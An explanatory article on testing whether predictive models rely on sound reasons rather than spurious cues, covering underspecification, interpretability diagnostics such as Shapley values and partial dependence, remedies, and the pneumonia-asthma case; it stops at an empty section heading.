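# Checking that a predictive model is right for the right reasons

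## How a model can be accurate for the wrong reasons

A predictive model is a rule that uses measurements, called predictors, to estimate a quantity nobody has measured yet, called the target. A water company might predict tomorrow's river level (the target) from rainfall and snow depth (the predictors). In machine learning, a computer adjusts the rule until its estimates match a set of past cases, called the training data. Practitioners then check the rule on held-out data, cases from the same collection that they kept out of the fitting, usually chosen at random.

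A low error on held-out data means that the model works on new cases of the same kind, but it doesn't show what the model relies on. Two models with the same error can use quite different predictors, and one of them may fail when someone applies it in another country or decade. Some practitioners therefore write down in advance how each predictor should affect the prediction, then check whether it does in the fitted model.

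Analysts use interpretations to examine how a model makes its predictions. A global interpretation summarises how the model uses a predictor across the whole dataset, while a local interpretation describes how the predictors contributed to one prediction. Either can describe the model badly. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) calls an interpretation's faithfulness to the model its descriptive accuracy, and distinguishes this from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data.

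### Two models of heating demand

Held-out error cannot settle whether a model is accurate for the right reasons. Suppose a town's daily heating demand is exactly 100 − 4T, where T is the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius, and the hours of daylight D in the town's records always equal 8 + 0.4T. Model A predicts demand as 100 − 4T, while model B ignores temperature and predicts 180 − 10D. Substituting the daylight rule into model B gives 180 − 10(8 + 0.4T) = 100 − 4T, so both models have zero error on every day in the training and held-out data. A larger test set from the same town or a different measure of error would not distinguish them.

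Then somebody uses both models further north, where a late spring day can have 16 hours of daylight and a temperature of 5 degrees.

| Day | T | D | True demand | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, cold day | 5 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Home, warm day | 20 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Further north | 5 | 16 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

Model B's prediction is off by 60 units because, in the town where it was trained, 16-hour days were always 20 degrees. A global interpretation would have exposed the problem before the model was used anywhere else, by showing that predicted demand falls by 10 units for each extra hour of daylight and does not respond to temperature.

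Daylight is a spurious cue in this example, meaning that it is associated with the target in the training data but not in general. Machine-learning researchers also call a spurious cue a shortcut. Model B fails on transfer, which is the use of a model in a place, period or population other than those in its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reviews many cases of shortcuts, including a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the hospital's scans. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, the model could make fairly good predictions from the hospital alone.

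### Underspecification

Models A and B are two members of a much larger family. Take any number c and form the model

100 − 4T + c(D − 8 − 0.4T).

The bracket is zero on every day in the town's records, so every member of the family fits them perfectly, and the records contain no information about c. Setting c to 0 gives model A, and setting it to −10 gives model B. On the northern day the bracket equals 6, so the prediction is 80 + 6c, which can be any number depending on c. If a fitting procedure returns a single value of c, that value came from something other than the records, such as a default in the software.

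This condition is called underspecification, and the usual reference for the term in machine learning is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A procedure for building models is underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. Other researchers had already studied this multiplicity, partly under other names. D'Amour and colleagues added the claim, supported by experiments, that it is a key reason models behave poorly once deployed.

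The simplest of these experiments is a simulated epidemic in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. Its course depends on the transmission rate and the average time a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one divided by the infectious period, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. A transmission rate of 0.25 a day with 20 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a transmission rate of 1.2 with one infectious day. Yet at the peak, nearly half of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits that match the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. They could also shift the forecast just by changing the starting value for the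 fit. The model's equations were exactly those that had generated the data, so a model can have the right mechanism and still forecast badly because its parameter values are wrong.

A polygenic risk score is a linear model that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, such as pressure inside the eye. Many variants are so closely correlated that a modeller keeps one from each cluster and drops the rest. Researchers built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept, using training data from a mostly British population in the UK Biobank, a large health database. All the scores did about equally well on held-out British data, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so a modeller who picked the best score on the British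 test would have learned very little about which score to use elsewhere.

Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. The team retrained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only small things such as the random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices), and found evidence of underspecification in every application. Researchers are still working on the problem in medical imaging. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to the uncertainty that a model's advantage should exceed before a researcher claims that it beats another model.

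In all these cases, a sound model could have matched the held-out accuracy of the flawed one, but the data did not distinguish between them. Sometimes, though, using the spurious cue improves held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on the surgical ink with which doctors had marked lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the ink carried real information, and the model with the lowest held-out error would have to use it. Someone who wants a model that ignores the ink must then accept a worse test score. Underspecified problems do not force this choice between a plausible model and an accurate one.

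Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, gives a counterpart to the heating example with real measurements. She fitted two linear models that infer air temperature from partly different sensors, and tested them on a later period after a gap. The models had comparable errors in both periods, as well as comparable calibration (whether the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors) and responses to noise in the inputs. Yet the difference between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature. The demonstration is small, with one dataset and sensor sets picked to make the point, but it shows that even a test on a later period can miss such a disagreement if the test compares only the size of the errors.

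### Three meanings of a "right reason"

Daylight was clearly a wrong reason for predicting heating demand, but people mean at least three things by a "right reason".

One kind of right reason is the causal mechanism. Temperature is a right reason in this sense because changes in temperature cause changes in demand. Most interpretations do not identify causes. Murdoch and colleagues point out that interpretable machine learning generally describes non-causal relationships, and that causal claims need their own methods and ultimately experiments. In physics, Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) set the strictest standard in *Unknown Unknowns*, where a model is correctly specified only if it contains the right causal structure. They concede that observation cannot confirm this, since a model may reproduce all the available data through the wrong process.

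Another meaning is an association that stays stable across contexts, whether or not it is causal. For example, holding a candle under a thermometer's bulb raises the reading but doesn't change the town's demand for heat, so the reading doesn't cause demand. A model that uses thermometer readings will still predict well in other towns, as long as nobody artificially heats the thermometers. The effect of a cause can also change between contexts. If the next town has insulated its houses, demand there might be 60 − 2T. Temperature still affects demand, but at 5 degrees the true demand is 50 and model A still predicts 80.

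The third meaning is agreement with expert opinion, which is often what a check establishes in practice. Mengaldo (2025), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, proposes comparing the data a model relied on with what scientists believe about the problem. Agreement then supports trust in the model, and disagreement may be the start of a discovery. But an engineer who has run the town's boilers by the calendar for thirty years, and expects long days to need little heat, would be very pleased with Model B. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, make the same point about Shapley values, a popular method of dividing a prediction among its predictors. A model shown to use the expected inputs is consistent with prior expectations but may still be incorrect. Disagreement doesn't prove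 that a model is wrong, either. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the intended solution to a problem is "in the eye of the beholder", and that in medicine one may want a model to improve on the human rule.

A model that has to work somewhere new is right for the right reasons when its accurate predictions rest on relationships that also hold outside its training data. Nobody can observe this in advance for every place and year, so practitioners ask whether the model is physically plausible, meaning consistent with what they know about the process that produces the target. Plausibility is usually decent evidence that the relationships are stable, but its reliability depends on how well practitioners understand that process.

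### When the question matters

For some uses, it matters little why a model is accurate. If the town's heating company only ever forecasts for its own town, and daylight and temperature keep varying together, model B is as good as model A. It is also more convenient, because an almanac gives the daylight for any date years ahead. A random held-out test is a fair guarantee of average performance on future data from the same source. Žliobaitė also accepts that models which disagree about what they measure may still be useful for prediction, ranking or decision support. Gambhir and colleagues make a similar exception for a surrogate, a fast imitation of a slow simulation whose physics people already understand. They would let its inner workings stay opaque, but they still want users to know where it stops matching the simulation.

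The guarantee no longer holds when the source of the data changes, as when the model is used in a new region. A change in climate has the same effect even if the model is still used in the same town. If every day there becomes 3 degrees warmer, true demand falls by 12 units but day length stays the same, so model B overestimates demand by 12 units every day.

Models are even harder to rely on for decisions that change the system. Doctors draw ink around a skin lesion after they have judged it, so if a hospital uses a classifier to help form that judgement, a classifier that relies on the ink will have to work without it. For such decisions, a pattern that held under past conditions may not be enough. A forecaster can predict demand from thermometer readings, but someone who wants to lower demand has to know what causes it.

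Gambhir and colleagues give three reasons for physicists to care whether a model is right for the right reasons: validating the model, predicting beyond the data, and discovering something new. On prediction, they argue that a flexible model always has built-in biases towards some solutions, and users who do not know these biases cannot tell whether it will generalise. They contrast this with Newton's law of gravity, whose form alone shows users that they should not trust it as the distance between two bodies approaches zero.

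Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend harder tests for the same purpose. Besides splitting data at random, they would split it along physical boundaries, fitting a model to some experiments or energy ranges and testing it on others. Cosmologists do this when they fit a model to light from the early universe and use it to predict observations of the late universe. In the heating example, a single test on the northern town would have been enough to reject model B. But the method needs data from the other side of the boundary, which climate forecasters don't have for the next century.

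Odd results are harder to interpret when a model is used for discovery, because an unexpected dependence in the model might reflect a spurious cue, a programming error or a new fact about nature. A researcher who has already seen the result can argue for any of these explanations. Gambhir and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide in advance which findings would lead them to reject the model, investigate further or claim a discovery, much as physicists hide the final number from themselves until they have fixed the analysis.

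## Writing down expectations and testing them

Deciding in advance which findings would count against a model takes some organisation, because a model usually has many predictors and an analyst can examine each of them in several ways. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. For each predictor, write down how it should affect the prediction, why, and what result would count against this.
2. Choose the diagnostic that will test each expectation and the range of results that will count as a pass.
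3. Fit the model and check its accuracy on held-out data.
4. Run diagnostics on the whole model, then on single predictions.
5. Confirm or reject each expectation, and report the rejections with the rest.

The writing has to come before the fitting. Researchers working on maize trials, for example, fixed their expectations in advance.

### What to write down

A useful expectation covers the direction of an effect, its shape and rough size, and any interactions, meaning ways in which the effect depends on other predictors. For outdoor temperature in the heating example, an engineer might write:

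| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Direction | Demand falls as temperature rises |
| Shape | Close to a straight line |
| Size | 3 to 5 units per degree, at fixed daylight |
| Interactions | None with daylight |
| Reason | Buildings lose heat in proportion to the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature |
| Counts against it | A slope outside this range |

The words "at fixed daylight" matter because warm days in the town's records are also long days. Across those records, predicted demand falls by 4 units per degree in both model A (100 − 4T) and model B (180 − 10D), so testing an expectation about the overall pattern couldn't distinguish the two models.

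An expectation should specify the size of an effect as well as its direction. Model C predicts 140 − 2T − 5D. It belongs to the same family as A and B, with c = −5, so it also fits the town's records perfectly. On the northern day with 5 degrees and 16 hours of daylight, it predicts a demand of 50, when the true demand is 80. Model C would pass a test that required only that demand fall as temperature rises. It fails a test that requires a fall of 3 to 5 units per degree, because its predictions fall by only 2.

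*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) argues that scientists should treat explanations drawn from machine-learning models as hypotheses. In the paper, a testable hypothesis must meet two conditions: people would reject it under some circumstances, and it is precise enough for them to state those circumstances. "Temperature should matter" doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody has said how small the effect of temperature would have to be for the model to fail.

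A pass mark also has to allow for chance. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated a target on which one predictor had no effect, then fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to 100 cases. When they repeated the fit on ten fresh samples, the predictor's estimated effect curve varied, so any single curve could show an effect that wasn't there. An analyst can guard against this by requiring the curve's slope to stay within the expected range in, say, nine refits out of ten.

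Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, propose a formal test of whether a predictor matters to one prediction. They replace its value K times with values that are plausible given the other predictors, and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the original. The p-value is (1 + count)/(K + 1), which is 0.01 if none of 99 replacements gives such a result. Running many of these tests makes false alarms more likely. Molnar and colleagues put the chance of at least one at about 92 per cent with 50 irrelevant predictors and a threshold of 5 per cent. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests fixes this, but the tests then miss more real effects.

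### Accuracy comes first

An interpretation describes the model, so it is informative about the process behind the data only if the model predicts that process well. In another simulation, Molnar and colleagues fitted three kinds of model to a target with a curved effect and an interaction. The linear regression had a high error on both training and new data, and it could only show effects as straight lines. The random forest did far better on its training data than on new data, and its effect curves were jagged. The support vector machine had a low error on both, and its curves came closest to the true effects.

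A narrow confidence interval doesn't make up for a crude model. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) use a straight-line model to predict pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades. The predicted mathematics grade rises by 0.77 points for each additional point in Portuguese, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. That interval is calculated on the assumption that the straight-line model is correct. The paper warns that a model that predicts poorly is a poor basis for conclusions about the world.

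Fitting a simple model before a complicated one is also useful. An analyst can read the effect of temperature in model A directly from its formula, without a diagnostic. Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with linear regressions or decision trees and moving to a more complex model only if the gain in accuracy is large enough to matter. They cite an older comparison in which simple models often achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones.

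### How much a model relies on a predictor

In the diagnostics, f(x, z) is a model's prediction, where x is the predictor under test and z is all the other predictors. There are n cases, and yᵢ is the true value of the target in case i.

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when the analyst shuffles the values of one predictor among the cases:

importance = (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ\*, zᵢ)]² − (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ, zᵢ)]²

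Here xᵢ\* is the value that case i receives in the shuffle. Suppose the town's recorded temperatures have a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. The squared difference between two randomly chosen temperatures then averages 50. Model A's prediction changes by 4 units per degree, so shuffling temperature raises its squared error from 0 to 4² × 50 = 800. The rise is 0 for model B, which ignores temperature, and 2² × 50 = 200 for model C.

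Permutation importance doesn't show whether a predictor raises or lowers the predictions. The model 260 + 4T − 20D, another member of the family (c = −20), fits the records perfectly, but its predictions rise with temperature when daylight stays fixed. Shuffling temperature raises its squared error by 800, exactly as for model A. Permutation importance can therefore test an expectation about rank ("temperature matters more than daylight") or about how heavily the model relies on a predictor, but not about direction or shape.

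Predictors that vary together are another problem. An analyst can shuffle temperature and daylight as a pair to test an expectation such as "the weather and season matter", but this raises the error by the same 800 in all three models. Conditional importance instead shuffles a predictor only among cases with similar values of the others. In the town, days with the same daylight have the same temperature, so this shuffle changes nothing and every model scores 0. Molnar and colleagues point out that two closely dependent predictors can each look important under ordinary shuffling and unimportant under conditional shuffling, because each contains the other's information. They advise checking for such dependence first, using more than the usual correlation coefficient, which can be near zero when two predictors have a strong but curved relationship.

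### The direction and shape of an effect

Partial dependence is the average prediction as the analyst sets one predictor to each of a range of values v and leaves the others as observed:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, zᵢ)

Average daylight in the town is 10 hours, so model C's partial dependence on temperature is 140 − 2v − 50, or 90 − 2v. The slopes are −4 for model A, 0 for model B and −2 for model C. Only model A falls within the engineer's range of 3 to 5 units per degree.

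A partial dependence plot can test the expected direction, shape and size of an effect, but only on average. Molnar and colleagues simulated a target that falls by 6 for each unit increase in one predictor when a second predictor is negative, and rises by 6 otherwise. These opposite effects cancel out on average, so the plot for a random forest fitted to the data was almost flat. An analyst who expected the first predictor to have no effect would have thought the plot confirmed this, even though the predictor affects every case.

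Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves avoid the problem by leaving out the averaging. There is one curve for each case:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, zᵢ)

In the simulation, about half of these curves rise and half fall. ICE curves are therefore suited to testing expectations about interactions. If the engineer is right that temperature and daylight don't interact, the curves for different days should be parallel, as they are in models A, B and C.

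Both methods feed the model some strange inputs. To find the partial dependence at 20 degrees, the analyst gives every day in the records a temperature of 20, including days with only 8 hours of daylight, which in this town are always freezing. The model never met such a day in training. Accumulated local effects (ALE) keep closer to the data. The analyst cuts the range of the predictor into narrow intervals with edges v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on. Within each interval, they take only the cases that really fall there, move the predictor from the lower edge to the upper edge and average the change in the prediction. Adding up these changes gives the curve:

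ALE(vₖ) = Σₘ (1/nₘ) Σᵢ [f(vₘ, zᵢ) − f(vₘ₋₁, zᵢ)]

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to vₖ, and the inner sum runs over the nₘ cases in interval m. Analysts then usually shift the curve so that its average is zero. ALE can test the same kinds of expectation as partial dependence, and it gives the same slopes for the three heating models. Like partial dependence, it is an average, so it can hide opposite effects.

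### Accounting for one prediction

A Shapley value is a predictor's share of the difference between one prediction and a baseline, averaged over the orders in which the analyst can add the predictors. Let w(S) be the model's average prediction when the analyst knows only the predictors in a set S. With p predictors in all, the value for predictor j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ w(S and j) − w(S) ]

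The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of predictors in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the predictors in S come before j. With 20 predictors there are over a million sets to evaluate, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample of orderings.

On a day in the town with 10 degrees and 12 hours of daylight, all three models predict 60, against an average of 80, so the Shapley values for temperature and daylight must add up to −20. The split between them depends on how the analyst fills in a predictor that is not yet in the set. The interventional method draws the missing predictor's values from the whole dataset, regardless of the predictors already known. For model C, setting temperature to 10 while daylight keeps its average of 10 hours gives 140 − 20 − 50 = 70, which is 10 below the average. If daylight comes first,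 temperature lowers the prediction from 70 to 60, again a fall of 10. The Shapley value of temperature is therefore −10 in model C, and the same working gives −20 in model A and 0 in model B.

The conditional method fills in unknown values only with ones that occur alongside the known values. In the town, a temperature of 10 always comes with 12 hours of daylight. Adding temperature first therefore lowers the prediction from 80 to 60 in every model, and adding it after daylight changes nothing. The average is −10 for all three models, including model B, which doesn't use temperature. Molnar and colleagues say the interventional method, which they call marginal, gives insight into the model, while the conditional method gives insight into associations in the data. An analyst needs the interventional method to find out what a model relies on.

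Shapley values can also summarize the whole model. Pierzyna, Basu and Saathof (2025) used them in *OTCliM* to check whether models of optical turbulence, the fluctuations in air that blur telescope images, had learned physically plausible relationships. They averaged each weather variable's absolute Shapley values over all cases. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the resulting ranking can confirm that a model uses the expected variables, but not that it uses them in the right direction. To check the direction, an analyst has to plot the signed values against the predictor.

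Shapley values and permutation importance can disagree completely without either being wrong. Molnar and colleagues trained a model to predict a target from 20 random predictors unrelated to it. Permutation importance on new data was about zero for every predictor, because none of them helped the model predict the target. The Shapley values showed that the model still relied on a number of them. Someone checking for spurious cues wants to know about that reliance, whether or not it lowers the error.

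A perturbation test is more direct. The analyst changes an input in a stated way and checks whether the prediction moves as expected:

change = f(xᵢ + δ, zᵢ) − f(xᵢ, zᵢ)

Making a day 3 degrees warmer without changing its length should lower demand by 9 to 15 units. Model A's prediction falls by 12, model C's by 6 and model B's not at all. The inputs the analyst changes determine what the test can detect. Later in spring, a day that is 3 degrees warmer is also 1.2 hours longer, and if the analyst makes both changes, every model's prediction falls by 12. A warmer climate doesn't change day length, so changing temperature alone is the right test before using a model for climate forecasts.

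| Diagnostic for temperature | Expectations it can test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Rank, strength of reliance | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Partial dependence (slope) | Average direction, shape, size | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| ICE curves (slopes) | Interactions, effects in single cases | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| ALE (slope) | Average direction, shape, size near real cases | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Interventional Shapley value | Share of one prediction | −20 | 0 | −10 |
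| Conditional Shapley value | Associations in the data | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Perturbation, 3 degrees warmer | Response to a stated change | −12 | 0 | −6 |

Diagnostics of the whole model come first because they show which predictors, and which parts of their ranges, to examine more closely. Diagnostics of single predictions then show whether the average pattern holds for individual cases, especially unusual ones.

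### When a model fails an expectation

Models B and C fail because they are wrong, which is easy to see in an example whose true rule is known. With real data, a model can fail for several other reasons.

The data may be faulty. If the town's records had given temperature in Fahrenheit, a model with exactly the right rule would have a slope of about −2.2 units per degree and would fail the engineer's test. Checking units, labels and sensors takes little effort, so it is a sensible place to start.

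The expectation itself may be wrong. In a town with insulated houses, where demand is 60 − 2T, a model that had learned the true rule would have a slope of −2. Model C has the same slope in the original town, where it is an error. The diagnostic gives the same result in both cases, so the analyst has to go back to the reason they wrote down for the expectation. Here the reason was heat loss from buildings, so the analyst has to check how well the buildings are insulated.

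Fitting other kinds of model can help narrow down why a model violates an expectation. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) suggests trying many model families and checking whether their interpretations agree. If most equally accurate models meet the expectation and one doesn't, that model is the more likely cause. If they all violate it in the same way, the data or the expectation is more likely at fault.

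The diagnostic may also have described the model badly, which can cause false passes as well as false rejections. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, combined measurements of iris flowers and breast tumours in one dataset, so that a neural network could use either to separate two classes. Average test accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network depended on them. But LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case, identified only one important predictor, a tumour measurement. Researchers have since measured such errors using models whose workings they already know.

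Finally, the test may have used inputs that can't occur. Consider a fourth model, which adds a squared term to model A:

100 − 4T + (D − 8 − 0.4T)²

The bracket is zero on every day in the town's records, so this model also fits them perfectly. Its partial dependence on temperature has a slope of −4 + 0.32(v − 5), which is −0.8 at 15 degrees and +0.8 at 20. The model fails the engineer's test, but only because partial dependence combines warm temperatures with the daylight of cold days. ALE, which makes small changes to real days, gives a slope of about −4 at every temperature, so the model passes.

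Whether to trust the pass or the failure depends on where the model will be used. The failure doesn't matter in the town, where the strange combinations never arise, but it does matter further north, where they do. On the day with 5 degrees and 16 hours of daylight, this model predicts 116 instead of 80. Molnar and colleagues note that extrapolation can mislead someone studying a model's behaviour on realistic data, but is the right choice for someone studying its behaviour outside that data. An analyst should therefore decide which inputs are possible where the model will be used, not only in the training data.

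### When a model passes

*Usefulness of interpretability methods to explain deep learning based plant stress phenotyping* (2020) compares ways of explaining neural networks that diagnose plant stress from photographs. It starts from the common premise that a network is making the right decision for the right reasons if the features it uses make physiological sense. This premise holds only if a network with bad reasons would probably have shown different features.

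Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is right if a wrong model would pass as well. Suppose an analyst thinks a model is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that a right model would pass a test 95 per cent of the time. If a wrong model would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is right from 50 to only 51 per cent. If a wrong model would pass 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises it to 90 per cent. Conditional Shapley values are an extreme case in the heating example, because models A, B and C all get −10, so a pass is no evidence that a model is right.

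Boge and Mosig take a similar, broadly Bayesian view, in which evidence supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts it and its rivals predict the opposite. Their example is Robert Brown, who saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Either a vital force in the pollen or the motion of the water could explain this. Brown then saw the same motion in particles of inanimate material, which ruled out the vital force. An analyst can choose tests the same way, by naming the most likely wrong model and finding a test where its predictions would differ from those of the right one. For model B, that means changing the temperature without changing the daylight.

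Inventing an explanation after seeing a plot doesn't test anything. Someone who sees model C's slope of −2 might decide that the houses are well insulated, and someone who sees model B's flat line might attribute it to the thermostats. Either explanation could be true, but no plot could have proved the analyst wrong if they were willing to explain whatever appeared. Boge and Mosig compare this to the "just so stories" of evolutionary biology, in which an inventive enough biologist can find a use for any trait. An explanation like this can still become a proper hypothesis if the analyst derives a new prediction from it and tests that prediction on other data.

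Three studies that Boge and Mosig discuss show how much the follow-up matters. In one, a neural network classified images of tissue as containing a tumour or not, and a heatmap marked the regions behind each decision. These regions might have been tumours or just bright patches. The researchers stained the same tissue samples to locate the tumours independently, and the results agreed with the heatmap. Boge and Mosig remark that this gave an understanding of the network rather than of cancer, but an understanding of the network is what someone checking it needs.

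Another network identified tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair. Its heatmaps highlighted mucus-rich regions, which doctors already associated with the defect. Boge and Mosig do not count this as a test of the medical theory, because the researchers used that theory to interpret the heatmaps. The result could still count as a test of the network if the researchers had predicted it beforehand and a network relying on a spurious cue would have highlighted other regions.

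The last study was about chemical compounds that act on two proteins at once. Shapley values suggested that the models relied on a caffeine-like part of the molecule to identify these compounds, and the models misclassified nearly all the single-target compounds that contained it. The researchers searched the literature and found independent experiments in which a different set of caffeine derivatives acted on both proteins. This is decent evidence that the link is real, although a search for supporting studies is an easier test to pass than an experiment designed to disprove the link. Boge and Mosig suggest a harder test that would compare a diverse group of compounds containing caffeine with a group that lacks it.

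Even strong confirmation of an expectation doesn't identify a cause. Molnar and colleagues simulated data with five predictors, three of which did not cause the target. A linear model that explained 94 per cent of the variation gave all five predictors coefficients of about the same size, between 0.32 and 0.34 in absolute value.

### Responding to a fault

If the analyst concludes that the model relies on a spurious cue, the most reliable remedy is better data. In the heating example, adding a single northern day to the records is enough, because model A is the only model in the family that fits that day.

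Dropping the suspect predictor takes less work. Without daylight, the fitting procedure can return only model A. But other predictors may carry the same information. If the records include the date, for example, a flexible model can approximate daylight from it. A suspect predictor may also be useful in some cases and misleading in others, and dropping it removes the useful information along with the misleading.

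A monotone constraint requires a model's prediction to only rise, or only fall, as a given predictor increases. Earthquake engineers have built such constraints into their models. The heating models have a slope of −4 − 0.4c on temperature, so a rule that demand never rises with temperature allows any c of −10 or more. The rule excludes the model 260 + 4T − 20D but not models B and C, because it restricts only the direction of temperature's effect and can't correct an error in its size.

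Another option is to penalise wrong explanations during training. Ross and colleagues introduced an early version of this for neural networks in 2017. An expert marks the inputs that should be irrelevant, setting Aₙd to 1 if input d should not matter in case n and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd × gₙd)² + a standard penalty on large weights

where gₙd is the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with that input. (More exactly, it is the gradient of the summed logarithms of the predicted class probabilities.) The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

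The heating family shows why the penalty can work without any loss of accuracy: the prediction error is zero for every c. The gradient of the prediction with respect to daylight is c, so if the engineer marks daylight as irrelevant, the penalty is proportional to c² and training selects c = 0, which gives model A. But the penalty imposes the engineer's expectation whether or not it is true, so if the engineer wrongly marks temperature as irrelevant, training selects c = −10, which gives model B.

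Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent in the test. With a penalty on the pixels in the square, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the level the same network reached on the original images. Ross and colleagues warn that analysts can't choose λ by accuracy on held-out data that contain the same cue, because a model that relies on the cue will also score well on those data. They suggest raising λ until the penalty and the prediction error are about equally large.

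When experts don't know which inputs to mark, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks and let an expert choose among them. They penalise each network for relying on the inputs that earlier ones used most. On the digits, the second network recovered the normal accuracy, but later ones sometimes used the square again, so the expert's choice still matters.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the penalty to a real problem in plant science. They trained networks to recognise a fungal disease in discs of sugar beet leaf laid on agar, a jelly. With hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs, the network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and diseased samples) of 99 per cent. This was suspiciously high for a difficult task, and heatmaps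 showed that the network was using the agar around the leaf. Experts marked the background as irrelevant, and the team retrained the network with a penalty for relying on it.

Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95 per cent. A model that has learned to satisfy a diagnostic will pass it, so the more convincing evidence came from new test images in which Schramowski and colleagues had replaced the background with a uniform average. With one choice of average, the original network scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82 per cent. With another, the original scored 81 per cent and the corrected one 87 per cent, so the benefit depended heavily on the replacement. On ordinary colour images, they could not completely stop the network from using the background.

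If none of these remedies works, the owner of the model can restrict its use. Model B is still good for forecasts in its own town, provided users can tell when it no longer applies. Its error is 10 units for every hour by which daylight differs from 8 + 0.4T. A rule against using it when the difference exceeds half an hour would keep the error within 5 units, and would have excluded the northern day, when the difference is 6 hours.

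## Pneumonia patients with asthma

Restricting a model to familiar conditions works only if using the model doesn't change those conditions. In the 1990s, doctors and computer scientists trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Several models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data, but a hospital that acted on it could have sent home people who needed intensive care.

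### The original models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 American hospitals. The 46 predictors included age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, about one in ten of whom died.

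The models ranged from logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability, to a neural network. The team wanted to find people who could safely stay at home, so they counted deaths among the patients whom each model rated most likely to survive. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of the patients in each model's safest 30 per cent died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, and the team estimated that reliably distinguishing the other models from logistic regression would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients.

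One of the eight was a set of if-then rules learned by a program. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had described this method two years earlier in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. When they made the program weight a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, its rules marked 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, and 15 of these died.

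The problem came to light because people could read the rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one rule gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the researchers were sure that the neural network had too. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the predictors, but they worried that the network might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could read its weights and change the one for asthma.

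This choice sacrificed some accuracy. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The network's advantage was about 0.02 on these data, but on the project's other dataset it scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes that second dataset of 2,287 patients treated in hospital or at home. A neural network was the best of the 11 models they tried on it.

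### Why a true pattern was dangerous

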